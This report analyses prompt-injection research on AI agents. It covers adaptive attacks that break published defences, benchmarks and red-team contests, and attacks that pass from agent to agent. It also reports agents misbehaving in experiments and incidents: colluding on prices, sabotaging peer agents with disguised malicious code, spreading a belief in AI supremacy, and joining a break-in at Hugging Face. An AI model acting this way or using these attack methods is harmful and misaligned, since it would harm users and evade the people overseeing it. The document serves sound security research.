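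Investors are also funding companies that sell protection for other firms' agents. One of them, NeuralTrust, advertises that it has raised $20 million. The investors presumably expect customers to want more protection than the large vendors provide. But these start-ups have to sell a product, so their funding is weak evidence that anyone is paying for basic research.

### Results against stronger attackers

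A low attack success rate may mean that the model is strong or that the attacker is weak. Anthropic warns in several system cards that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its own results include two clear examples.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5, with extended thinking and no extra safeguards, had resisted every attack in a test of computer use. The attacks came from Shade, an automated system made by Gray Swan that adjusts its attacks to the model's responses. It had 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade, and the following February Anthropic reported that this version had succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios.

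Something similar happened with coding. In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5. For the September report, Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. Anthropic reported that the new version succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts, and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. With probes on, 18.2% of attempts still succeeded, including at least one in every scenario.

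These figures aren't forecasts of real attacks. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup, and someone who makes 200 attempts on one company risks getting caught. Anthropic calls the new attacker highly permissive for these reasons. Still, the July figure of 0.56% wasn't a forecast either, and a well-funded attacker might be able to practice on a copy of a common setup. The difference between the two results shows how much they depend on the attacker's effort.

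Part of the weakness in the September tests came from another safeguard, one meant to prevent misuse. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request as a possible cyberattack, they can pass it to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. In the test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.8% of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 handled itself. With the stronger attacker, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 also went through Opus 4.8.

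Anthropic found and published a prompt injection flaw that someone testing only Fable 5.1 would have missed, and says it is working on a fix. This supports the view that vendors are taking injection seriously.

The browser result also needs caution. In September Anthropic explained that testers had developed its browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the 129 scenarios in July worked the same way, nobody had designed the attacks to beat Opus 5 or auto mode. The zero result would then show that attacks which once worked no longer do, which is real progress but much weaker evidence about what a new attacker could achieve.

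Gray Swan's benchmark has the same limitation. Its attacks come from competitions, and Anthropic notes that models that took part in them tend to do worse because people tailored the attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore leaves them out, which makes the comparison fairer but means the published rates describe models the attackers had not studied.

### Why one score is not enough

A company's choice of test can change which model looks safest. TechRepublic reported that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. The order was reversed in Gray Swan's tests, where Luna was by far the weakest. A customer who saw only OpenAI's figures might reasonably have picked Luna for its security.

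The ranking of Anthropic's models also changes from one test to another. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, Mythos 5 was more resistant than Sonnet 5, at 2.6% against 5.9%. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Anthropic published both results, so there is no sign that it was hiding the worse one. But a less open company could publish only the test on which its model did better, without reporting any false figures.

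Early in 2026, buyers could hardly compare one vendor's figures with another's. OpenAI has since published results at one, ten and fifteen attempts on the benchmark that Anthropic uses. Vendors may therefore be moving towards comparable figures without a regulator forcing them to, which gives outside researchers a little less reason to work on making figures comparable than they had in the spring.

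Gray Swan discovered that some tests labelled "without thinking" had mistakenly let the newer Claude models think, and Anthropic corrected the September figures. The error doesn't change the overall findings, but it took months to find even though specialists had run the tests.

The tests can also leave out the route an attacker takes. VentureBeat describes an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated days after Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer. An injection hidden in a harmless-looking file made the agent send confidential data out through Anthropic's own API, which the product's restrictions allowed it to contact. The attack worked against Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Either a more resistant model or a better list of permitted addresses would have helped, but the list is part of the product, so a model's score doesn't measure it.

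### Whether vendors expect to solve the problem

Vendors have been fairly cautious in public about their progress. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" when it released Opus 4.5. It said it was aiming for agents that can handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk", a more modest goal than eliminating the risk. A month later, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

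Anthropic sounded more confident with Opus 5. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, said that combining a resistant model, probes and auto mode brings the attack success rate down to "~0". The test results available in July supported his claim. Anthropic's published results for the stronger coding attacker in September don't directly refute it, because they cover probes but not the full combination with auto mode. But they do suggest that "~0" described the attacks Anthropic had tried when he made the claim.

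In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) wrote that preventing injection is impossible in the general case but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". A year earlier, he had complained that most developers were pretending the problem didn't exist, so his change of tone is some evidence of progress. One reader objected that the claim of impossibility may hold for today's models but not for a model with a different design.

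Most of the progress vendors have reported comes from better training, better filters and tighter restrictions around existing kinds of model. Each of these lowers the success rate of attacks soon enough to help sell the current product. A new design would be expensive, might make the model worse at other things, and would compete with methods that already bring the published rates down to a few per cent. A vendor could reasonably put it off for years, so outsiders may have more to add by working on new designs.

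## What public benchmarks and published attacks add

Vendors' system cards rely heavily on tests that outsiders built or helped to build. If such tests change how vendors defend their agents, a researcher can do a lot of good without inventing a defence. The case for this work is much weaker if vendors would soon have built equally good tests themselves, or if they cite outside results without changing their defences. There is strong evidence that outside testing exposes bad defences, but much less that it has led vendors to change their products.

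### How AgentDojo works

Much of the later work builds on *AgentDojo*, a free benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four settings where an agent might work: an office with email, a calendar and shared files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. While doing its job, the agent comes across the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as an email or a web page. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

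AgentDojo scores usefulness and security separately. One score is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Another is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack, without harmful side effects. A third, the attack success rate, is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero but would also score zero for usefulness, so a vendor can't do well on both just by making its agent refuse more. Ordinary code does the scoring, for example by checking whether money has left the account. Some other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

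A weak model can also look secure because it can't carry out the attacker's plan. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and thought this might be the reason. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how AgentDojo checks for this. The tester gives the agent the attacker's goal as if the user had asked for it, to see whether the agent can do it.

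Debenedetti and colleagues also tested making an agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted text. This cut the success rate of their attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o to 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the restriction couldn't help.

Debenedetti and colleagues wanted others to keep adding attacks to AgentDojo, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. But many later researchers tested their defences only against the attacks that came with AgentDojo.

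### Who uses it

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, was using AgentDojo by January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

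Staff at CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding more dangerous attacker goals, such as running a malicious program or stealing all of a user's files. Their version, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, is free for anyone to use. AgentDojo, which a few academics built, saved two governments some of the work of building a test from scratch.

Researchers at AI companies use AgentDojo too. Meta tested its LlamaFirewall guardrails on it, and researchers at Google and ETH Zurich used it to test CaMeL, a defence that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data. Debenedetti is first author on the CaMeL paper as well. Their choice suggests they consider AgentDojo a reasonable test, but it doesn't show that any company changed a product because of a bad score.

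### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may only recognise those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, using attacks that could adapt to each defence. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. In the main automated attacks, a language model proposed some text, a program scored how well it worked, and the model used the score to write something better. One version also used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model during the attack.

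| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Wording added to the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Wording added to the prompt | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
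| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |
| Check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Protection fell sharply from the levels first reported. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. With these defences, the attacks supplied with AgentDojo had success rates as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported rate of 2% on the same benchmark. These figures would have badly misled anyone who used them to choose a defence.

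People did even better than the automated attackers. HackAPrompt, which runs public contests in attacking language models, organised one for the study, and more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Collectively, they beat all 40 challenges. On a selection of scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, the contestants as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

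A defence that someone has broken isn't necessarily useless. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of computing power could get through, not how hard it would be. The contest gives some idea of the effort. In one pair of challenges with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. That is about one success in 250 tries instead of one in nine, and a company might well notice 250 strange emails. On one setting of GPT-5, however, MELON didn't help. Submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it on five of the six models or settings. Each comparison covers a single task, so these figures are rough.

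Contests and well-funded automated attacks are expensive, and other researchers can't easily repeat them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a cheaper test built on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark. The attacker is given only how often an injection works, not which defence the agent has. It gets six rounds to improve the injection with the help of another language model. The same injection has to work on agents with different user requests, as it would if a criminal left it on a web page.

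Even this modest attacker did much better than a fixed attack. The table shows the attacker's success rates against four defences for an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detects injected text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detects injected text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
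| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard did better here than in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, where attacks got past it 71% of the time. Their attacker could see the detector's confidence, which makes it much easier to improve an injection, and the agents and tasks were also different. Results also depend on the model. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate rose only from 0.0% to 4.6%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence at all, so a company could add a useless detector to Haiku and still report an excellent result against that attack.

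Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked much better when the user's request was vague. With the PIGuard detector on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the action to a document, for example by telling the agent to do everything on a to-do list. An injection can then look like another item on the list, so the detector finds nothing suspicious. This breakdown is more useful to a vendor than an average score because the vendor could make its agent ask for confirmation when a request leaves the action to a document.

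### Defences outside the model

Some newer defences use ordinary software to limit what an agent can do, whatever it has read. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) worry in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that researchers' confidence in these defences is poorly founded, because most of the impressive results come from fixed attacks. Progent, which checks each of the agent's actions against a set of rules, reportedly cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL reportedly stopped all attacks of the kind it was designed to stop, while the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without CaMeL.

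Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent themselves, using a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed by hand to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but they used a weak model and only one attack template, and they say a stronger, optimised attack still needs testing.

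AutoDojo tests these defences more broadly, and they mostly held up. Under Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the attack success rate stayed at or below 11% even for the vaguest requests. The main weakness was in defences that still rely on a language model for some decisions. DRIFT uses one to decide whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and the adaptive attacker more than doubled the success rate against it on every model tested. This gives vendors a reason to prefer fixed rules wherever they can write them.

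These defences can make agents less useful. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. With DRIFT, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2%. Progent and ROPE lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points. Some of the researchers behind AutoDojo also helped develop PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE, so their good result for ROPE needs independent confirmation, though their poor result for PIGuard is easy to believe.

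Companies that sell security products have a stronger conflict of interest. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) is by Deep, Emmons and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Swept AI. They hid secrets in a chatbot's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether used alone or with other defences.

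However, the test counted a leak only if the chatbot's output contained, word for word, a secret, the chatbot's name or a long phrase from its instructions. The filter blocked almost exactly those outputs, and a secret leaked in altered form would not have counted. The experiment also covered only users who attack a chatbot directly, not injections in an email or web page. The general advice to enforce security in ordinary code is sensible, but the perfect score is poor evidence for it. The paper also recommends tools like Swept AI's own.

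### Public contests and who pays for them

Contests produce far more attacks than a research team could write. Deep and colleagues report that an earlier HackAPrompt contest, which Schulhoff and others described in 2023, collected more than 600,000 attacks from people around the world. Gray Swan's contests have had the clearest influence on vendors' system cards.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The prizes came to $171,800, and the sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Experts from the UK institute and its American counterpart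 decided the difficult appeals. Gray Swan then chose 4,700 of the attacks for its ART benchmark.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest, which covered only indirect injections. For a share of $40,000, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply didn't reveal this to the user. Of the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The UK institute and AI companies sponsored the contest. Anthropic had proposed it, Meta's staff helped to develop the scenarios, and OpenAI and both government institutes gave feedback.

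So the vendors pay for much of this outside testing and help design it. This makes Gray Swan less independent, since it needs the companies whose models it ranks. But contestants didn't know which models they were attacking, and Gray Swan published the success rate for each model, including its partners' models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that comparisons like this can help users choose between models. A buyer has more reason to trust these comparisons than a figure from a vendor that wrote the attacks, ran the test and scored the results.

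The contest also produced findings that a vendor testing only its own model would have missed. The attacks that broke Anthropic's Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Gray Swan also selected attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL for this comparison, and none of them worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made mainly from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

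A few contestants were also unusually good. One wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A vendor could employ someone just as talented, but it would have to know whom to hire, while an open contest finds such people without that knowledge.

### Whether to publish the attacks

Published attacks can help criminals. Nasr and colleagues accept that people could misuse their methods but argue that not publishing would be more dangerous, because companies would keep deploying defences that only look secure. Debenedetti and colleagues also think the benefits of a reliable benchmark far outweigh the help it gives attackers. Ma and colleagues released both their attack program and a library of finished injections for different models and defences.

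Dziemian and colleagues were more cautious. They published the test environments but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models. Each participating company got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while the British and American institutes got everything. The paper describes the most widely effective attacks only in general terms.

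Keeping attacks private also prevents vendors from training their models on a public list. But the companies that took part received the attacks on their own models. If a company trains on these, its model will probably do better on a benchmark drawn from the same contest, whether or not it has become harder for a new attacker to hijack. Outside researchers have to ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them. Small companies that aren't partners get the least information, and they may need it more than anyone else.

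Publication keeps most of its benefit even when researchers withhold ready-to-use attacks. A company doesn't need the text that defeats its detector to learn from Nasr and colleagues that the detector is unreliable, and a government institute can check the claim privately. But withholding the text gives only limited protection. AutoDojo's attacker needs six rounds and access to a commercial language model, so a competent criminal could build something similar. Secrecy mainly slows down less skilled criminals, though there may be many of them.

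The arguments are different for a flaw in a single product. PromptArmor could report the Superhuman flaw privately because one company could fix it, but nobody can privately warn every firm that uses a common type of detector. In Anderson and Moore's evidence from ordinary software, disclosure led to faster repairs but also more attacks, which suggests that both sides of this dispute are partly right. The evidence supports publication more strongly where a repair exists.

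### What vendors did with the results

Outside tests have clearly influenced what vendors report. Zou and colleagues reported attack success rates on the ART benchmark at one, ten and a hundred attempts, and Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 did the same. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which may put pressure on the company with the worse figures.

It is harder to show that outside work changed the defences themselves. In July 2025, after a contest that OpenAI had helped to sponsor, Zou and colleagues listed attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning among the most common successful strategies. In Gray Swan's later contest, such attacks had the highest success rate of 27 strategies. Yet GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released after Zou and colleagues' paper, was still highly vulnerable to an attack of this type. OpenAI's own GPT-Red found the version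 that the company eventually trained against.

If these were essentially the same attack, publication didn't lead to a quick repair, and OpenAI may not have needed outsiders to find the problem. The contests could still have influenced OpenAI's staff, some of whom gave feedback on the later paper. Without OpenAI's account, nobody can credit the contests with the improvement in GPT-5.6. The Superhuman case is much better evidence of influence, because the report, the repair and their dates are on record.

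Citations are even weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues and Narisetty and colleagues both cite *The Attacker Moves Second* as a reason to test defences against adaptive attackers. The paper has evidently influenced how other researchers work, but neither group works for a large vendor. Even a citation in a system card might show only that someone at the company had read the paper.

*The Attacker Moves Second* is also a poor example of what outsiders contribute, because nine of its fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to the paper, one author at OpenAI and another at Anthropic proposed the attack based on reinforcement learning, and three at Google DeepMind independently suggested something similar. If people at several companies had the same idea, one of them would almost certainly have tried it without any outsider. The attacks broke Google's Model Armor,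 among other products, which is evidence that company researchers will expose weak defences too.

But outsiders suggested that paper's contest, which beat every challenge. They were two people from HackAPrompt and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, who also worked on AgentDojo. One of the HackAPrompt organisers was also at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Some of the people behind ART were at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Safety-motivated researchers therefore already do this work, often alongside the vendors.

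AgentDojo is a better example of independent work. Its developers were at ETH Zurich and a small company, Invariant Labs, and two of them had Swiss public funding. They released it in June 2024, well before Gray Swan's contests, and governments, companies and other academics built on it. Someone else would probably have made a similar benchmark eventually. One called InjecAgent already existed, but it only tested how an agent responded to a single malicious tool result, not whether it could complete a whole task. AgentDojo's main benefit was probably that it provided a better common test earlier, when few people were working on the problem.

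A fixed benchmark loses much of its value once vendors do well on it, which happened to ART in little more than a year. Someone has to keep replacing the attacks, and Gray Swan intends to do so with regular contests. Vendors have good reason to keep paying for these contests because they need fresh attacks to train against. They have less reason to test the free detectors and filters that a small firm might install, since most of those are other people's products. AutoDojo, which tested several of them, came from three universities.

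## Manipulation of agents by other agents

The benchmarks and contests discussed so far mostly test what happens when a person plants text where an agent will read it. Agents also read text from other agents, because companies increasingly split large jobs among several of them. One agent might read documents while another searches a database and a third writes code. An attacker who can get one agent to mislead the others may not need to reach them directly. Some researchers think vendors neglect this problem, which would make it a good choice for safety researchers who want to avoid duplicating vendors' work.

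Agents can mislead each other in at least three ways. An injected instruction can tell each agent that reads it to pass it on. A deceptive agent can give another agent false information. Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without an outside attack. Ordinary injection defences help mostly against the first of these.

### Injections that copy themselves

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, designed an injection that spreads through a team of agents like a computer virus. The attacker hides it in an email, a PDF or a web page. The agent that reads the document drops its own task, carries out whatever part of the attack its tools allow, and copies the whole injection into its message to the next agent. To steal data, for example, an agent with database access adds customer records to the message, and an agent that can run code sends them to the attacker, though neither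 has opened the infected document.

Lee and Tiwari compared the self-copying injection with a simpler one that only told the first agent to pass on a command. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the simpler injection often failed to get past the second agent, so it was no use for a data theft that needed three. The self-copying injection got further. But when all the agents could see every message, data theft in larger teams worked slightly better without copying, probably because copying gave each agent one more thing to get wrong.

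They also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the injection reached all 10 residents in 4.7 rounds. Doubling the population to 20 increased this to only 6.3 rounds. Each agent recalled only a few memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. The spread depended on a line in the injection that instructed this model to give it the top score of 10. Without that line, GPT-4o rated the injection at about 2, and the injection died out after three rounds.

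Lee and Tiwari tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it, which on its own cut the attack's success rate by only 5%. Marking untrusted text with a special symbol still let 76% of attacks through, but combining the two stopped all of them. That result deserves little confidence. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand and tested them on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are long out of date. The marking method also comes from Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues later beat more than 95% of the time with adaptive attacks.

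Outside the simulated town, all of these attacks began as ordinary indirect injections. A vendor that teaches its agents to ignore instructions in documents will stop most of these attacks at the first agent. Later agents may trust another agent more than a web page, so some extra work is necessary, but vendors have nearly the same reasons to do it as they have to defend against any other injection.

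### Ideas that spread by persuasion

An agent might also pass something on because another agent has persuaded it to. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for ideas that spread this way. Papadopoulos and Shah were on a research fellowship run by Anthropic, and their two co-authors work there.

In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers secretly instructed one of them to spread a belief and allowed it only to send messages to the others. They used a language model to rewrite the instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread the belief best. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the idea that AI systems should be free of humans and dominate them. An agent counted as infected if it ended up clearly advocating the belief in the notes it kept for its future self.

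The whale belief spread easily among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They turned from their assigned work to writing software for translating whale calls. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted it often wrote files and scripts to preserve it, and discussed "purging" agents that hadn't. Truly harmful actions were rare. Both kinds of belief spread poorly when the first agent could talk to only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest.

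Another experiment tested whether an idea could travel further. Agents met in pairs and afterwards remembered only what they had saved in files. This time, each message asked an agent to do something specific and then pass the message on. One message made agents write an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, another made them delete a user's files, and a third made them run an installation script from an unknown source. Papadopoulos and colleagues found versions of these three messages and a fourth that spread on both Haiku and Gemini Flash. A fifth message, meant to make agents leak secrets, had some success on Gemini Flash but never spread on Haiku.

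If an infected agent infects a share p of the agents it meets, the infection grows when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. In this experiment, 88% of infected agents saved the message in a file that became part of their standing instructions, and these agents infected 55% of the agents they met. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and infected 17%. Overall, p is 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17, or about 0.5, so the infection would grow if each infected agent met more than two others.

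However, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. The warning kept working when the researchers evolved new messages to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. The attack also mostly failed when agents met through a simulated social network, where they were more suspicious and had other posts to read. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such messages but no evidence of a very successful one. They conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

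That seems fair, because a mind virus takes effort to make and may not work on other models. An attacker who controls one agent on a shared computer usually controls the computer already, so they don't need to convert the other agents. Still, most of the tests used two small models, chosen partly because they were susceptible, and gave the agents only a short time to act. Resistance doesn't depend only on how capable a model is. In the paired experiment, Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku.

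The risk could grow as companies give different agents different permissions, since an attacker may then have to go through other agents to reach a powerful one. For now, a vendor or a small deployer can get most of the protection by adding a paragraph of warning to its agents' instructions. Outside researchers could help by publicizing the warning and continuing to test it, but manipulation between agents is a poor example of a problem that companies can't or won't solve.

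A warning may not help if an agent can't recognise that anything is spreading. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used the fact that mentioning certain numbers makes a language model favour an unrelated word. Mentioning 613, for example, makes the small model Qwen2.5-7B more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. They told the first of six agents to love such a number and share its enthusiasm with the second, which then talked to the third, and so on. They threw out any conversation that mentioned lions.

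The bias weakened along the chain but still reached the end. On average across the ten numbers most strongly linked to lions, the first agent named the lion 20 times as often as it did with random numbers, the third five times as often and the sixth about twice as often. Lions were one of the stronger cases, and only three of the ten animals tested showed a statistically significant effect in the sixth agent.

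Weckbecker and colleagues then looked for a more worrying effect, using numbers that made the model more or less truthful on a test about common misconceptions. In a chain of three agents, the last one answered 74.2% of questions correctly after a conversation about "truthful" numbers and 73.8% after one about "deceitful" numbers. The same model scored 78.7% with neutral instructions and no conversation. So talking about any numbers seems to have lowered accuracy far more than the hidden signal did.

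The researchers argue that the attack would evade filters because the messages contain nothing suspicious. That is plausible, but their main experiments didn't include a filter. The link between a number and a word also differs from model to model, so the bias probably wouldn't pass through a team whose agents run on different models. The effect is real and nobody fully understands it, so it is a reasonable subject for basic research, but it isn't yet of much use to attackers.

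### Agents that lie to other agents

A dishonest agent can do harm just by reporting something false that another agent relies on. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of how well Claude models notice such false reports. A "listener" agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot observe. Four scouts send it reports, each covering part of the truth. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. The scouts' reports overlap, so a false one will eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

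Anthropic compared each model with two simple strategies. One trusts every report and averages them. The other ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it in a way that identifies it as the liar. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, stayed near 0.85 accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios Anthropic tried.

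The improvement is encouraging, since vendors may get some protection from lies by making their models more capable. But the liar in this test was a script that didn't adapt. An adaptive liar could be honest for a long time and lie once, when it mattered most, or lie only about things no other scout could see. Tests with fixed attacks made many injection defences look much better than they were, and a test with a scripted liar could likewise overstate how well models resist lies.

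Making agents more suspicious also has a downside, which Anthropic measured in a "hidden profile" task. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in a hiring or investment decision. The facts that all four knew supported the wrong option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and the group could find the right answer only if agents disclosed these facts and the others believed them. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, because the facts they all knew misled them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models understood the evidence and failed only when they had to exchange it.

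The listener in the scout task should doubt one of its sources, but the group in the hidden-profile task should believe an agent that disagrees with everyone else. A vendor that just trained its agents to trust each other less would probably improve the scout result and worsen the hidden-profile result. Mythos 5 did well on both, so the two aims are compatible, but cheaper models may keep failing for some time. Many customers use those models for routine work, where companies are likely to run large teams of agents.

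### Bad behaviour without an outside attacker

Groups of agents can also go wrong when nobody sets out to mislead them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups in which every agent behaves well when tested alone but tends to adopt the majority's view. Such a group can have two stable states, in which nearly all the agents hold either an acceptable position or a harmful one. Once the group has moved to the harmful state, the agents' tendency to follow the majority keeps it there.

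An attacker could exploit this by adding agents that never change their minds. Suppose the tipping point is 20% and the group has 100 agents. The attacker adds 20 stubborn ones, waits for the others to adopt the harmful position, and then removes the 20. The remaining agents keep holding the position because they reinforce it in each other, and a later investigator will find no attacker. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) recounts a similar result from economics. Ellison proved in 1993 that when players deal mainly with their neighbours, an inferior strategy can take over a network very quickly.

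Anthropic saw agents behave badly in two of its own experiments. In one, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. The agents began colluding almost as soon as they had a private channel, and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, they watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny. This isn't strictly manipulation of one agent by another, because the sellers' owners all gain at the expense of the customers, who aren't the ones paying the AI vendor.

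In the other experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. All the models tested soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's programs, and disguised malicious code as the work of another agent. The Mythos 5 agents agreed on a truce in 98% of 120 runs, but in most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. Anthropic based the experiment on something it had seen in real use.

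It can be hard to tell whether agents are influencing each other or just behaving alike. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time on a joint programming project, 18 of them independently gave their first piece of work the same name. If many copies of one model misbehave at the same time, they may have made the same mistake separately. To show influence, an investigator needs evidence that one agent's messages changed what another did.

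AI agents influenced one another during the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant them to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents on this improvised message board joined the attack. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson reports that OpenAI's researchers told a security conference that some agents used methods others had shared, and that at least one reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing the same. *Interactive Alignment* (2026), drawing on the published reports, adds that an early agent misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test and shared its mistake along with its discoveries, and that later agents accepted both.

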